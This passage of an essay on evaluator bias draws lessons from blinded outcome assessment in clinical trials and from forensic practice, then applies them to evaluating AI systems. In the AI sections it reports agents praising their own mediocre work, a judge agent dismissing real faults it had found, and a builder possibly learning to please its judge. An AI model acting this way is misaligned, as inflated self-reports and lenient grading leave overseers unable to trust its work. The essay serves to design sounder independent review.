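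The two sets of assessors are then compared by dividing one odds ratio by the other:

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

A value of 1 means that the blinded and unblinded assessors agree about the treatment, and a value below 1 means that the unblinded assessors make the treatment look better. Suppose a trial has 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, and the event is a patient still being ill after a month.

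| Assessors | Treated, still ill | Untreated, still ill | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40 | 50 | (40/60) ÷ (50/50) = 0.667 |
| Unblinded | 32 | 50 | (32/68) ÷ (50/50) = 0.471 |

The ratio of odds ratios is 0.471 ÷ 0.667, or 0.71. The unblinded assessors counted eight treated patients as recovered whom the blinded assessors considered ill. This leniency distorts the comparison between the groups mainly because it depends on the treatment. If the unblinded assessors had done the same for eight untreated patients, the ratio would have been 0.97, and the comparison would have barely changed.

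### The same patients, judged twice

The cleanest comparison comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients, because only what the assessors knew differs. Salazar and colleagues (*Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, 2025) collected 66 trials with 9,451 patients. Most used this design or divided their patients between blinded and unblinded assessment. The main analysis, which used the 43 trials (7,055 patients) that had the necessary data, gave a ratio of odds ratios of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.55 to 0.92. Adding estimated figures for the other 23 trials made little difference.

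Salazar and colleagues describe this as a 29% exaggeration, because 0.71 is 29% below 1. This percentage is easy to misread because it applies to the odds ratio. In the example above, which has the same ratio, blinded assessors find that the treatment cuts the number of ill patients by 10, while unblinded assessors find a cut of 18, so the benefit looks 80% larger to the unblinded assessors. If a useless treatment left half of the patients ill in both groups, a ratio of 0.71 would make it seem that only about 42% of the treated patients were still ill.

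Earlier studies with the same design had similar results. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) examined trials with a yes-or-no outcome for each patient. A 2016 review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, gives the ratio for subjective outcomes as 0.64 and also reports a clear bias for rating scales and for the time until an event. But Salazar's team took some of its trials from earlier studies of this kind, so the newer result rests partly on the same evidence.

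The researchers also scored how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial, and the scores had no detectable relation to the size of the bias (P = 0.99). This is weak evidence against the idea that involvement damages judgement, because 43 trials are few for detecting such a relation, and knowing the treatment may be enough to bias an assessor who had little to do with the trial. How subjective the outcome was did not predict the bias either, but 30 of the 43 trials had highly subjective outcomes, so there was little variation to study.

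The bias was larger in trials with industry funding, where the ratio was 0.57. A financial stake would produce this pattern, but the interval (0.37 to 0.88) easily includes the overall figure. The difference may also arise because companies fund different kinds of trial.

### Comparisons that found no bias

The Cochrane review compared treatment effects estimated from committees' verdicts with those estimated from the verdicts of site assessors (the hospital staff, researchers or patients who first record an outcome). It covered 47 trials with 275,078 patients, all with events that required some judgement. On average, using the committee's verdicts made no difference to the estimated effect. The ratio of the two estimates was 1.00, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.04.

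Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reached a similar result for stroke. Pooling 14 trials gave a ratio of 1.02, and none of the trials they reviewed would have reached a different conclusion without its committee. In three trials they examined closely, committees and site assessors agreed about 90% of the time on whether a patient had had the event in question. In another trial, the two groups agreed only 54% of the time on the much vaguer question of how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious complication. Committees cost up to about £136,000 per trial, and an average of nearly £2,300 for each verdict they corrected.

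Cancer researchers have a comparable safeguard, in which blinded experts re-read the scans that show whether a tumour has grown. Brown, Msaouel and colleagues (2025), in *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology*, found 45 trials that used such a review to check their main analysis. The two analyses led to the same conclusion in 35 trials and to different conclusions in one. The other nine trials did not clearly report what the review had found, and researchers with an awkward result would have a reason to report it vaguely. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (2023) lists three older comparisons of how many tumours responded to treatment. One found that local doctors overestimated the response by 17.5%, and the other two found no overestimate.

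Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared whole trials with one another. They used 142 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several trials on the same question), each of which included both blinded and unblinded trials. To study the blinding of assessors, they could use 46 of these, containing 397 trials with subjective outcomes. The ratio was 1.01, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18. It was 0.94 for the least subjective of these outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the opposite of the expected order, though both intervals were wide.

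Moustgaard and colleagues had not expected this, and still recommend blinding until someone has repeated the study. Moustgaard also co-wrote the 2025 study that found a ratio of 0.71.

### Why the results differ

The Cochrane result is the easiest to reconcile with the others. In 35 of its 47 trials, the site assessors were already blinded, so the review mostly compared one blinded judgement with another. It shows that a committee adds little in that situation. Only the other 12 trials provide evidence about unblinded site assessors.

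Moustgaard's result is harder to explain. When researchers compare separate trials, the unblinded ones may differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients were or how strictly they followed the treatment. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may more often test a treatment under everyday conditions, where it works less well, which would hide some of the exaggeration. However, trials that don't blind their assessors also tend to have other weaknesses, which would normally make the lack of blinding look more harmful than it is. Chance alone doesn't explain the result either, because even the lower end of the interval, 0.86, is well above 0.71.

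The trials that assess each patient twice may also be unusual. Few researchers organise two sets of assessors, and those who do may be the ones who expect the two sets to disagree. If so, 0.71 would be a fair estimate for trials with a known problem but too pessimistic for the rest. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), which pooled comparisons within trials and between trials, concludes with moderate certainty from the within-trial comparisons that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits. The between-trial comparisons point the same way, but with low certainty.

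The type of outcome also matters, because a doctor's hopes can influence a subjective rating but are very unlikely to change whether a death is recorded. Studies that combine deaths and laboratory results with subjective ratings will therefore find a smaller average bias than studies of subjective ratings alone. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01 from four studies that combined these outcomes.

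An average of 1 can also hide biases in opposite directions. Some unblinded assessors may favour the new treatment, while others may mark it down for fear of favouring it. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (2017) concludes that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes unpredictably, in both size and direction. Even if these biases cancel out across hundreds of trials, they can still distort the result of any single trial.

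Unblinded assessors probably bias subjective verdicts, sometimes badly, but the average bias over all trials is likely to be smaller than 29%. Even a small bias can change a trial's result. Godolphin and colleagues cite a simulation based on five stroke trials, in which misjudging about 2% to 6% of patients in favour of one treatment was enough. Random errors would have had to affect about 65% of the events to change the result of a simulated trial with 5,000 patients.

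### Bias in the file

A blinded committee sees only what someone else has put in the file. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) therefore sets two conditions for an unbiased verdict: the assessors must not know the treatment, and knowledge of the treatment must not have influenced the information they receive. An unblinded researcher who summarizes each case may play down the symptoms of patients on the new drug, and even a careful committee will then underrate those symptoms.

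The neurologists on MR CLEAN's committee read the nurse's report of each interview, so they could correct a score that didn't fit the report but could not notice something the nurse had left out. The trial's form asked for a description in the patient's own words, which gave them some material the nurse had not interpreted.

Unblinded staff can bias a trial as much by selecting the cases a committee sees as by summarising them. Suppose a treatment is useless, and 50 of 100 patients in each group have a stroke. The unblinded hospital staff report 45 of the strokes among untreated patients but only 35 among treated patients, because they dismiss more of the borderline ones. The committee sees only the reported cases and correctly confirms them all. The resulting odds ratio is 0.66, so the useless treatment appears to work.

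The committee in this example also agrees perfectly with the hospitals, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.00. Agreement between committees and site assessors can therefore mean that both are right, or that the committee has inherited the site assessors' bias. To tell which, researchers need committees that found their cases in some other way, and the Cochrane review includes a few.

| Site assessors and source of the committee's cases | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
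|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 35 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Unblinded, cases found independently of them | 2 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.12 |
| Unblinded, cases chosen by them | 10 | 1.11 | 0.96 to 1.27 |

Unblinded assessors made the treatment look better than the committee did when the committee's cases did not depend on them. When the assessors chose the cases, this difference disappeared. This is roughly what one would expect from the stroke example, but the evidence is thin. The 0.76 figure comes from two trials, and all three intervals include 1. Cochrane reports that the differences between the groups are statistically significant (P = 0.03), but a standard test using only the published ratios and intervals gives P ≈ 0.16, so the result seems to depend on the method of analysis.

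There is a stronger argument against letting site assessors choose the cases, and it doesn't require them to be biased. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath examined the common arrangement in which the committee reviews only the events that a site reports. A real event now counts only if the site and the committee both recognise it. If their errors are independent, the share of events missed is

total miss rate = s + c − s·c

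where s is the site's miss rate and c is the committee's. A site that misses 20% of events and a committee that misses 5% together miss 24%, which is worse than either alone. False alarms become very rare, because both would have to make the same mistake. Kahan and colleagues point out that the arrangement is contradictory, since it distrusts the site when it reports an event but trusts it when it reports none.

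One recommendation is that sites send the adjudication committee every case except those that are definitely not events. This gives the committee more to review, but it prevents sites from excluding doubtful cases by not reporting them.

Patients and clinicians who know which treatment was given can shape the record before a site assessor sees it. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared trials closely matched for drug, dose and other features. Blinding the assessors made no difference to the harms recorded, with a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials. But the ratio was 0.68 when patients knew their treatment, and also when their doctors or nurses knew it, so these trials made drugs look safer. Patients decide which side effects to mention and doctors decide which to write down, so a blinded assessor may get an incomplete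 record. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because each 0.68 figure comes from only about 80 trials and the gap was just as large for objective outcomes, which should leave less room for selective reporting.

Brown and colleagues mention a related weakness in central review of cancer scans. The local doctor's decision can limit the evidence that the central reviewers get. Once the doctor decides that a tumour has grown, the patient may change treatment and stop having the trial's scans. If the central reviewers disagree with the doctor, they may have no later scans to show when the tumour did grow.

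Sometimes nobody can prepare a case file that is uninfluenced by knowledge of the treatment. In TRIGGER, a British trial of blood transfusions for patients with internal bleeding, each hospital followed one transfusion policy, so all its staff knew the treatment. Photographs of the bleeding were often unavailable, and a written account would have come from an unblinded doctor. Kahan and colleagues describe how the researchers instead changed the definition of renewed bleeding. Doctors often infer it from symptoms and blood tests, but the trial counted it only if someone saw active bleeding during an internal examination or operation. This definition left much less to interpret, but it missed a few patients who were too ill for the examination.

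In TAPPS, a trial of two ways to treat fluid around the lungs, the outcome was whether a patient had the fluid drained again, and the patient's own unblinded doctor would normally make that decision. Replacing this doctor was impractical because many doctors would have refused to enrol patients they could not then treat. The researchers let the doctor decide alone only if an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space around the lung. Otherwise, the doctor had to agree with a blinded colleague, and the blinded head of the trial settled any disagreement.

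### Failed blinding

An assessor may work out the treatment even if nobody reveals it. In IMS III, another trial of a procedure for stroke, assessors who had not been told the treatment rated each patient's disability and then guessed which group the patient was in. *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the assessors guessed correctly for 267 of 459 patients, or 58.2%. Given how often they guessed each group, they would have been right about 52% of the time by chance. They were very sure of their guess for only 28 patients, and were right for 24 of those.

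When assessors correctly guessed whether a patient had been treated, scores were better among treated patients and worse among untreated ones. Assessors who knew the treatment and scored generously would produce this pattern. So would unbiased assessors who saw that a patient had recovered well and guessed that the procedure was why. Most assessors said they based their guesses on how much the patient had improved, but the data fit both explanations.

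van der Ende and colleagues suggest asking for a guess both before and after the assessment. A correct guess beforehand cannot come from the outcome, so it would be better evidence of a leak. They also advise against offering "I don't know" as an answer, because people may choose it to seem properly blinded.

Keeping assessors blinded is hardest in trials of psychological treatments, where patients know which therapy they had and may talk about it. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 recent trials from leading journals. Assessors were blinded in 44 of them, but only 27 of the published accounts included an explanation of how the researchers had maintained the blinding. Most of those 27 trials relied on measures such as asking patients not to mention their treatment. A patient who follows that request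 may still reveal the treatment by using an idea learned in therapy.

Some trials replaced assessors who had learned which treatment a patient received, and two recorded the interviews. If a patient said something that revealed the treatment, staff could remove that part of the recording and have someone else rate the rest.

### From patients to AI systems

The assessors in these trials usually knew the treatment, but they had seldom invented it. The evidence is therefore mostly about the effects of expectations and hopes, and we can learn little from it about how familiarity affects people judging their own work. It also can't show how much blinding would help builders, because they will usually recognise their own design even when it is unlabelled. Blinding is more promising for evaluators who did not build the system but know which result their employer wants.

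A company could use blinded assessment when it compares a new model with the one it already sells. Staff who take no part in the judging would give both models the same tasks, remove the names and mix the answers. The evaluators would then look for faults without knowing which answers came from the new model. Clinical trials can blind assessors in this way because they include untreated patients. Many decisions about releasing a model have no such comparison group, because evaluators judge a single system against a fixed standard and know which system it is. Adding answers from an older model would make blinding possible.

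Style can reveal an author, much as a patient's vocabulary can reveal a therapy. A company could test its human evaluators as the stroke researchers did, by asking them to guess which model wrote each answer. This test would be less useful for model judges. In Li and colleagues' study of preference leakage, judges could not recognise answers from models trained on the judges' output, yet several still favoured those answers, so a guessing test would not have detected their bias.

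The lessons about preparing the file probably transfer best, because they depend on who controls the information and hardly at all on medicine. An engineer who sends a review panel only the conversations that look worrying is like a hospital that reports only the events it believes are real. Adding a random sample of the other conversations would let the panel estimate how many problems the engineer missed. A coding agent that summarizes its own work for a reviewer is also preparing the file, and it has even more influence than the unblinded researcher in Kahan's example, because it did the work under review.

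AI developers have some advantages over medical researchers. Software can record everything an agent does, so a panel can read the original record instead of a summary, and can often run the same task again. Developers can also plant known faults to check a panel's verdicts, whereas most medical researchers cannot know for certain which verdicts were right and have to treat the committee's as the standard. But complete records are often far too long to read. In Anthropic's search for incidents, a simple scan chose which records Claude reviewed, much as trial sites choose which suspected events to pass to a committee, so the search could not find incidents that the scan missed.

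TRIGGER's solution also has a close counterpart in software, where a test that anyone can run replaces an opinion about whether code works. The evaluator's hopes or loyalties have little effect on the test result. Testing has the same drawback as TRIGGER's stricter definition, since a fault that no test covers goes uncounted, like the bleeding in a patient who was too ill to examine.

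## When to bring evaluators in and what to show them

A reviewer who reads a design in its first week can point out a fault while the team can still fix it by editing a page. Once the company has trained a model on that design, fixing the fault may take months. But if the reviewer suggests a different way to filter the training data and the team adopts it, the reviewer is then partly judging their own idea, and has also learned what the builders expect to see. Each further round of advice adds to this involvement, so the people who help most during the work become less suitable for the final evaluation.

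A person can see a project with fresh eyes only once, although time away may partly restore that perspective. A developer can start a language model in a new conversation as often as they like, but the model's training stays the same.

### A fresh session compared with a second look

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its own work better in a new session. The test used 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. For example, one program for counting Korean business days treated Saturday as a working day. Song later used the same 30 items to compare reviewers from different companies.

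Song compared four kinds of review and ran each three times on every artifact. In two of them, the model reviewed the artifact in the session that had produced it, either once or a second time with its first review still visible. In the other two, the model reviewed the artifact in a fresh session, with or without the user's original request.

The reviews were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors the reviewer finds.

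F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If five errors are planted, a reviewer who reports five problems and finds two of the errors scores 40% on precision, recall and F1. A reviewer who reports 15 problems and finds three of the errors has 60% recall but 20% precision, so the F1 falls to 30%.

| Review | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
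| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, artifact and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh session with only the artifact did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over the fresh session that included the request was not quite significant (p = 0.057), and its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

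The first version of the paper reported clear advantages over all three. Song later checked the records and found that 92% of the findings in the third run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Those findings may not have been the model's unedited output, so Song excluded the run. It had scored only 19.4%, and including it would make all three advantages significant. Song has not been able to verify the other runs either.

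Even the result that survived depends heavily on one run. The fresh session beat the second same-session review by 18.5 points in the first run and 2.5 in the second, then trailed it by 0.2 in the third. The significance test used each artifact's average over the runs, so it gives little indication of whether repeating the reviews would reproduce the advantage.

A model that can see its first review may also leave out problems it has already reported, which would lower the second review's score even if the two reviews together had found more errors. Song did not track individual errors from one review to the next. The same-session reviews were also in Korean, while the fresh ones were in English. Claude may reason better in English, but the scoring software compared the findings with Korean descriptions, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

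The test also may not have closely resembled an ordinary conversation. Song ran every review through a tool that starts each reviewer with an empty context, and the description of the method omits how the same-session reviewers received their history. If Song pasted the history into the request, the artifact would not have appeared as the model's own reply, the condition in which self-attribution bias is strongest.

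All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The fresh session with only the artifact found 48% of factual errors but only 13% of the errors that would stop something working in its intended setting. Song can't tell how much the low scores reflect hard errors, a weak reviewer or the scoring software. The software counted every finding that didn't match a planted error as wrong, although Claude may have made other, real mistakes in the artifacts. Still, a developer who relied on any one of these reviews would probably have missed most of the faults.

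Seeing the original request did not help the fresh reviewer, and may have hurt. But a reviewer could catch most of the planted errors, such as contradictions and wrong numbers, without knowing the request. The request should matter more when a program works perfectly but does something other than what the user wanted, which was not one of Song's five types of error.

Song also used fresh sessions to review the paper itself. One found 15 errors in the draft. Another then found ten problems with the references, including seven entries with wrong or invented author names. The first published version still incorrectly said that the four kinds of review had ranked in the same order in all three runs, and it attributed figures to Tsui that are not in Tsui's paper. A reviewer with only the draft could hardly have caught these last two mistakes, because finding them required the experimental records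 and Tsui's paper.

### Separate agents for building and judging

Developers can also have a separate agent, with its own instructions and tools, judge the work. In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of such a system by Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs (InfoQ, 2026). Rajasekaran had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre, particularly in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

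The system for writing software had three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a builder wrote the program, and a judge used the running program as a customer would and graded it. Before each stage, the builder and the judge agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. If any of the judge's grades fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the builder received detailed criticism.

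The judge was separate from the builder but still too lenient in early runs. It found real problems, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable. Rajasekaran's main argument for a separate judge is that making one sceptical is much easier than making a builder self-critical.

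The account does not include a controlled comparison. Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the three-agent system the same request, for a program that lets people make their own video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player's controls, while the three-agent system's game was playable. But the three-agent system also had a planner, worked in stages and cost more than 20 times as much, and Rajasekaran knew which system had made each program when assessing them. A fair test would keep the plan and the budget the same and change only who judges the work.

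Rajasekaran later removed parts of the system one at a time, using the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and moved the judge's review to the end of the work. The judge was now unnecessary on tasks the builder could do reliably alone. On harder tasks it still found serious gaps, such as a music program's record button that recorded nothing. This is one engineer's impression, but it suggests saving evaluators for work near the limit of what the builder can do.

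In the staged system, the judge was an involved evaluator because it had helped set the criteria and its criticism shaped the work it graded next. In a related experiment on web design, a judge and a builder went through 5 to 15 rounds. The scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The builder may have been learning to please the judge. An involved judge can help improve the work, but a different agent should decide whether it is good enough.

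### Criteria and stopping rules set in advance

A team that decides what counts as a pass after seeing the results can set the standard to fit them. Writing the criteria first makes this harder. The experimental evidence again comes from studies of failing investments, so it is more about whether people stop a failing project than whether they notice its faults.

Simonson and Staw compared six ways of reducing escalation of commitment. The most effective were holding people accountable for how they made the decision, making bad results less threatening, and having people set minimum targets that would force a change of policy if missed. Given the failed replication, this is weak evidence for setting targets.

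*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives who had to decide whether to abandon a failing product. Neither better information nor a stopping rule they had written themselves at the launch did much to reduce their commitment. The most effective aids were a stopping rule fixed for them in advance and handing the decision to someone new. The new decision-maker was slightly less committed to the product than executives with a fixed rule, but neither aid removed the bias completely.

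The two studies disagree about rules that people write for themselves, because Simonson and Staw's participants also set their own targets. The result from the executives deserves more weight because an attempt to replicate the other study failed. It is also plausible that people find it easy to argue for exceptions to rules they wrote themselves. A company would therefore do better to have someone outside the team building the system write its release criteria.

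Pala, Vriens and Vennix object in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* that a fixed stopping condition discourages people from working out what is going wrong. For example, a model may fail a test because the test is broken, and a fixed condition would then block a sound release. Allowing exceptions brings back the original problem, unless the company decides in advance who may grant one and what evidence they need.

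Their own experiment tested ways to help people diagnose a failure. Students played a board member who had strongly supported a supermarket's strategy and then learned that it was doing badly. Those who received no help put an average of €624,000 into continuing it, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of factors to monitor and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another. Only the diagram had a clearly significant effect compared with no help, and it was not significantly better than the list. The students received these aids after the bad news, so the experiment doesn't show whether criteria written beforehand would have worked better.

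Criteria also influence the work if the builder can see them. In Rajasekaran's design experiment, the criteria included the phrase "museum quality", which made the designs look more alike. Builders need to know what they are aiming for, so a company can show them the criteria but withhold the test cases.

### Recording a verdict before seeing more

Evaluators sometimes need information that can also sway their judgment. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print, but the print can change what the examiner sees in the mark. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a mark to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) describes how the first examiner marked seven points before the comparison, then reinterpreted five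 of them to fit Mayfield's print better.

In sequential unmasking, the examiner analyses the mark and records the result before seeing the suspect's print, and documents any later change. The FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this order partly because of the Mayfield error, according to *Biased and Biasing* (2025).

*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) argues that documenting changes makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. It proposes that examiners also record how confident they are in each part of their first analysis. An examiner could then revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, while changing a confident one might require a blind review by a colleague. Other options are to cap the number of changes, or to let examiners add features but not delete any. The paper is a letter to a journal and doesn't test whether these proposals reduce errors.

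Ulery and colleagues studied examiners working in this order. They gave 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints each, using software that showed the suspect's print only after the examiner had marked up the other one. In 90.3% of the matches they declared, examiners had added or deleted features in the first print. Only one of the matches was wrong, and in that case the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print.

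A change of mind is therefore a poor sign of error by itself, because nearly all the correct matches also involved one. A second print can draw attention to features that really are there. Unusually large changes may be a better warning, but one error is too little evidence to judge how reliable that warning is.

In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of information order more directly. They recruited 252 people involved in investigating deaths and gave them four cases, each involving a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, along with a story and scene photographs that suggested either suicide or homicide. Some saw the autopsy photographs first and others the story first, and everyone gave an opinion after each stage.

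The published counts show that the story strongly affected the verdicts. Among those who saw the autopsy photographs first, about 80% of the initial verdicts of suicide or homicide were homicide, whichever story they would read next. After the story, that share was 94% in the group that read the homicide version and 5% in the group that read the suicide version.

Seeing the autopsy photographs first did not keep the story from influencing the final verdict. Among final verdicts of suicide or homicide, 95% agreed with the story when it came after the photographs, compared with 85% when it came before them. Participants may have given more weight to whatever they saw last. Many questions also went unanswered, so the ten-point difference is uncertain.

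The participants weren't necessarily wrong to agree with the story, because a wound often can't show who fired the gun. But their initial verdicts recorded what they could tell from the wound alone. Without that record, someone reading the final verdicts might have thought that the autopsy supported them.

Another person's conclusion can have a similar influence. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes a European study of firearms cases in which a second examiner checked the first one's work. The odds that the two disagreed were five times as high when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, uninformed ones would disagree in about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. A reviewer who has already seen a conclusion is a much weaker check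 on it, although more disagreement does not prove more accuracy.

### A schedule for one release

The following schedule combines the practices above for a hypothetical company building an AI agent that answers customers' questions and can refund up to $100 without approval. No one has tested the schedule as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Step | What the evaluator sees | Evidence |
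|---|---|---|
| An outsider writes the criteria | The specification | Tested on investment decisions, not on AI releases |
| An embedded reviewer advises the builders | Everything | The separate role is a proposal |
| A reserved evaluator records a verdict | The artifact, specification and criteria | Tested in parts, with mixed results |
| The company discloses the history | Development records, then explanations | Order tested on death investigators; it did not protect final verdicts |
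| The evaluator logs every changed verdict | Both verdicts and the new information | Used in a fingerprint study; benefit untested |

Before the work starts, someone outside the team writes the criteria, for example that the agent makes no more than two unauthorised refunds in 1,000 test conversations. This person also writes down that the first run counts, and names who can order another run if the test itself is broken. Whoever orders it has to give reasons before anyone sees the new result. The builders know the limit on refunds but don't see the test conversations.

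An embedded reviewer follows the work from the first week, reads whatever seems useful, and tells the builders about problems while they are still easy to fix. This reviewer keeps a dated record of the advice but has no vote on the release. Rajasekaran's judging agent would fit this role well.

Meanwhile, the company keeps another evaluator away from the project's meetings, demonstrations and progress reports. If this evaluator is a model, it needs a new conversation without notes from earlier ones. When the agent is ready, the evaluator tests it and records a verdict on each criterion, a level of confidence, and any other faults. The evaluator sees the embedded reviewer's conclusions only after recording these findings. The evaluator also needs full records of what the agent did, because a builder's summary can pass on the builder's bias.

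The evidence for this step is mixed. Sion and April's results support using a fresh tester, although fresh testers also raised more false alarms. Khullar and colleagues' results support reviewing in a new conversation, but Song found no reliable advantage in this over a single review in the old conversation.

The company then discloses the history, because the reserved evaluator may have misunderstood something that the builders could easily explain. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a later version of sequential unmasking that puts the most objective, most relevant and least biasing information first. Here the company would show the development test records first, then the embedded reviewer's notes, and the builders' explanations last. This order is a proposal for AI releases. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026) finds it unclear how even forensic investigators could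 apply the method at a crime scene.

The evaluator may now change any verdict, but records the old verdict, the new one, and the information that prompted the change. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for casework that a company could adapt.

Suppose the evaluator reports that the agent refunded the same order twice, then withdraws the fault because test records show that someone reset the test database between the two refunds. That is reasonable, since the agent could not have known about the first refund. The evaluator also reports that the agent refuses refunds to customers who write in Spanish, and withdraws that fault after the builders explain that they had always planned to add Spanish later. But the specification requires Spanish, and the log shows that the evaluator set this requirement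 aside because of the builders' explanation. A manager who saw only the final verdict would not know that either fault had been reported.

The company can't tell from the log alone whether disclosure improves the verdicts. If most changes turn faults into passes, the evaluator may be using the history to correct false alarms, or the builders may be persuading the evaluator to dismiss real faults. The company could find out by planting known faults in a test copy of the agent and counting how many the evaluator reports before disclosure and withdraws afterwards.

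If the reserved evaluator is a model, the company can get the two verdicts from separate new conversations, one with the history and one without. This would be better than asking for both in the same conversation, because Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to keep a first answer that they can see. The company could repeat each review a few times to see how much the verdicts vary by chance, then examine every criterion on which the two conversations disagreed.

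If the agent fails, the builders repair it and submit it again, but a human evaluator who has seen the history is no longer fresh. That person can still check whether the reported faults are gone, but someone new should judge the whole agent, since a repair can introduce faults elsewhere. A company that expects up to three attempts therefore needs to reserve three evaluators at the start and write new test conversations for each attempt, so that the builders can't pass by fixing only the cases that failed.

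## Where to place evaluators and what distance costs

A company that reserves three fresh evaluators still has to decide where to find them. They could work on another project in the same building, in a department with its own budget, or for a different organisation. Choosing evaluators further from the builder usually removes some causes of missed faults. But distant evaluators know less about the system and may have to ask the builder for any information they need.

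### Four positions

In the table, each position removes the causes that the one above it removes, plus those listed in its own row.

| Evaluator | Causes removed | Causes left | Knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | None | All | None |
| A colleague on the team | Having made this part of the work | Following its progress, the team's assumptions, a stake in the launch | What the author intended but never wrote down |
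| A separate unit in the same organisation | Having chosen the plan and watched it develop | The employer's stake, shared training and tools | Which parts the team rushed or never tested |
| An outside body | The employer's stake, if the builder neither chooses nor pays the evaluator | Beliefs common to the whole profession | Most of the above, plus whatever the developer withholds |

These are typical cases. A colleague who argued for the design in meetings may be as committed to it as its author, and a separate unit that attends every demonstration soon loses its fresh perspective. An outside body that depends on the builder for its fee has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors.

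Distance protects least reliably against shared errors. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked at universities on opposite sides of the United States and still made some of the same mistakes. An outside evaluator who reads an agent's records using the developer's own model may share more errors with the builder than a colleague in the builder's office who uses another company's model. The correlation in the joint-miss formula has to be measured, because an organisation chart is a poor guide to it.

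### Handing the decision to someone new

Common advice for failing projects is to let someone else make the next decision. Staw's experiment and Dhanda and colleagues' replication give this some support, since people who inherited an earlier decision invested less than those who had made it. Staw and Jerry Ross recommended such handovers to managers in 1987. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the advice in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (1989) with 123 employees who had managerial experience at an international engineering firm.

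The employees imagined running a division that had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. The division had spent $60,000, and a competitor now looked likely to win. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting the $100,000 back. Continuing would lose $80,000 on average, while stopping would lose a certain $60,000. Unlike Staw's task, this one therefore had a better answer, which was to stop.

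Half of the employees read that they had approved the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had approved it. Some also read that the decision had shown good judgement, while others read that it had shown poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster. The table shows how many chose to keep spending.

| Who approved the spending | Good judgement | Poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
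| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A handover helped when the company had excused the failure. When the company had blamed someone, the newcomers continued more often than the original decision-makers, although this difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.14 by a standard test on the published counts). Across both kinds of feedback, 50% of the original decision-makers and 45% of the newcomers continued, so the handover made little difference on average.

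Barton and colleagues suggest keeping the original decision-makers and presenting setbacks to them as failures. This is risky because a real manager who expects blame can stop reporting bad news, whereas their participants had accurate facts and nothing to hide. The participants had also only imagined approving the money. The wording of the choice varied along with the feedback, so one group could "save the remaining $40,000" while the other had to "accept a loss of $60,000".

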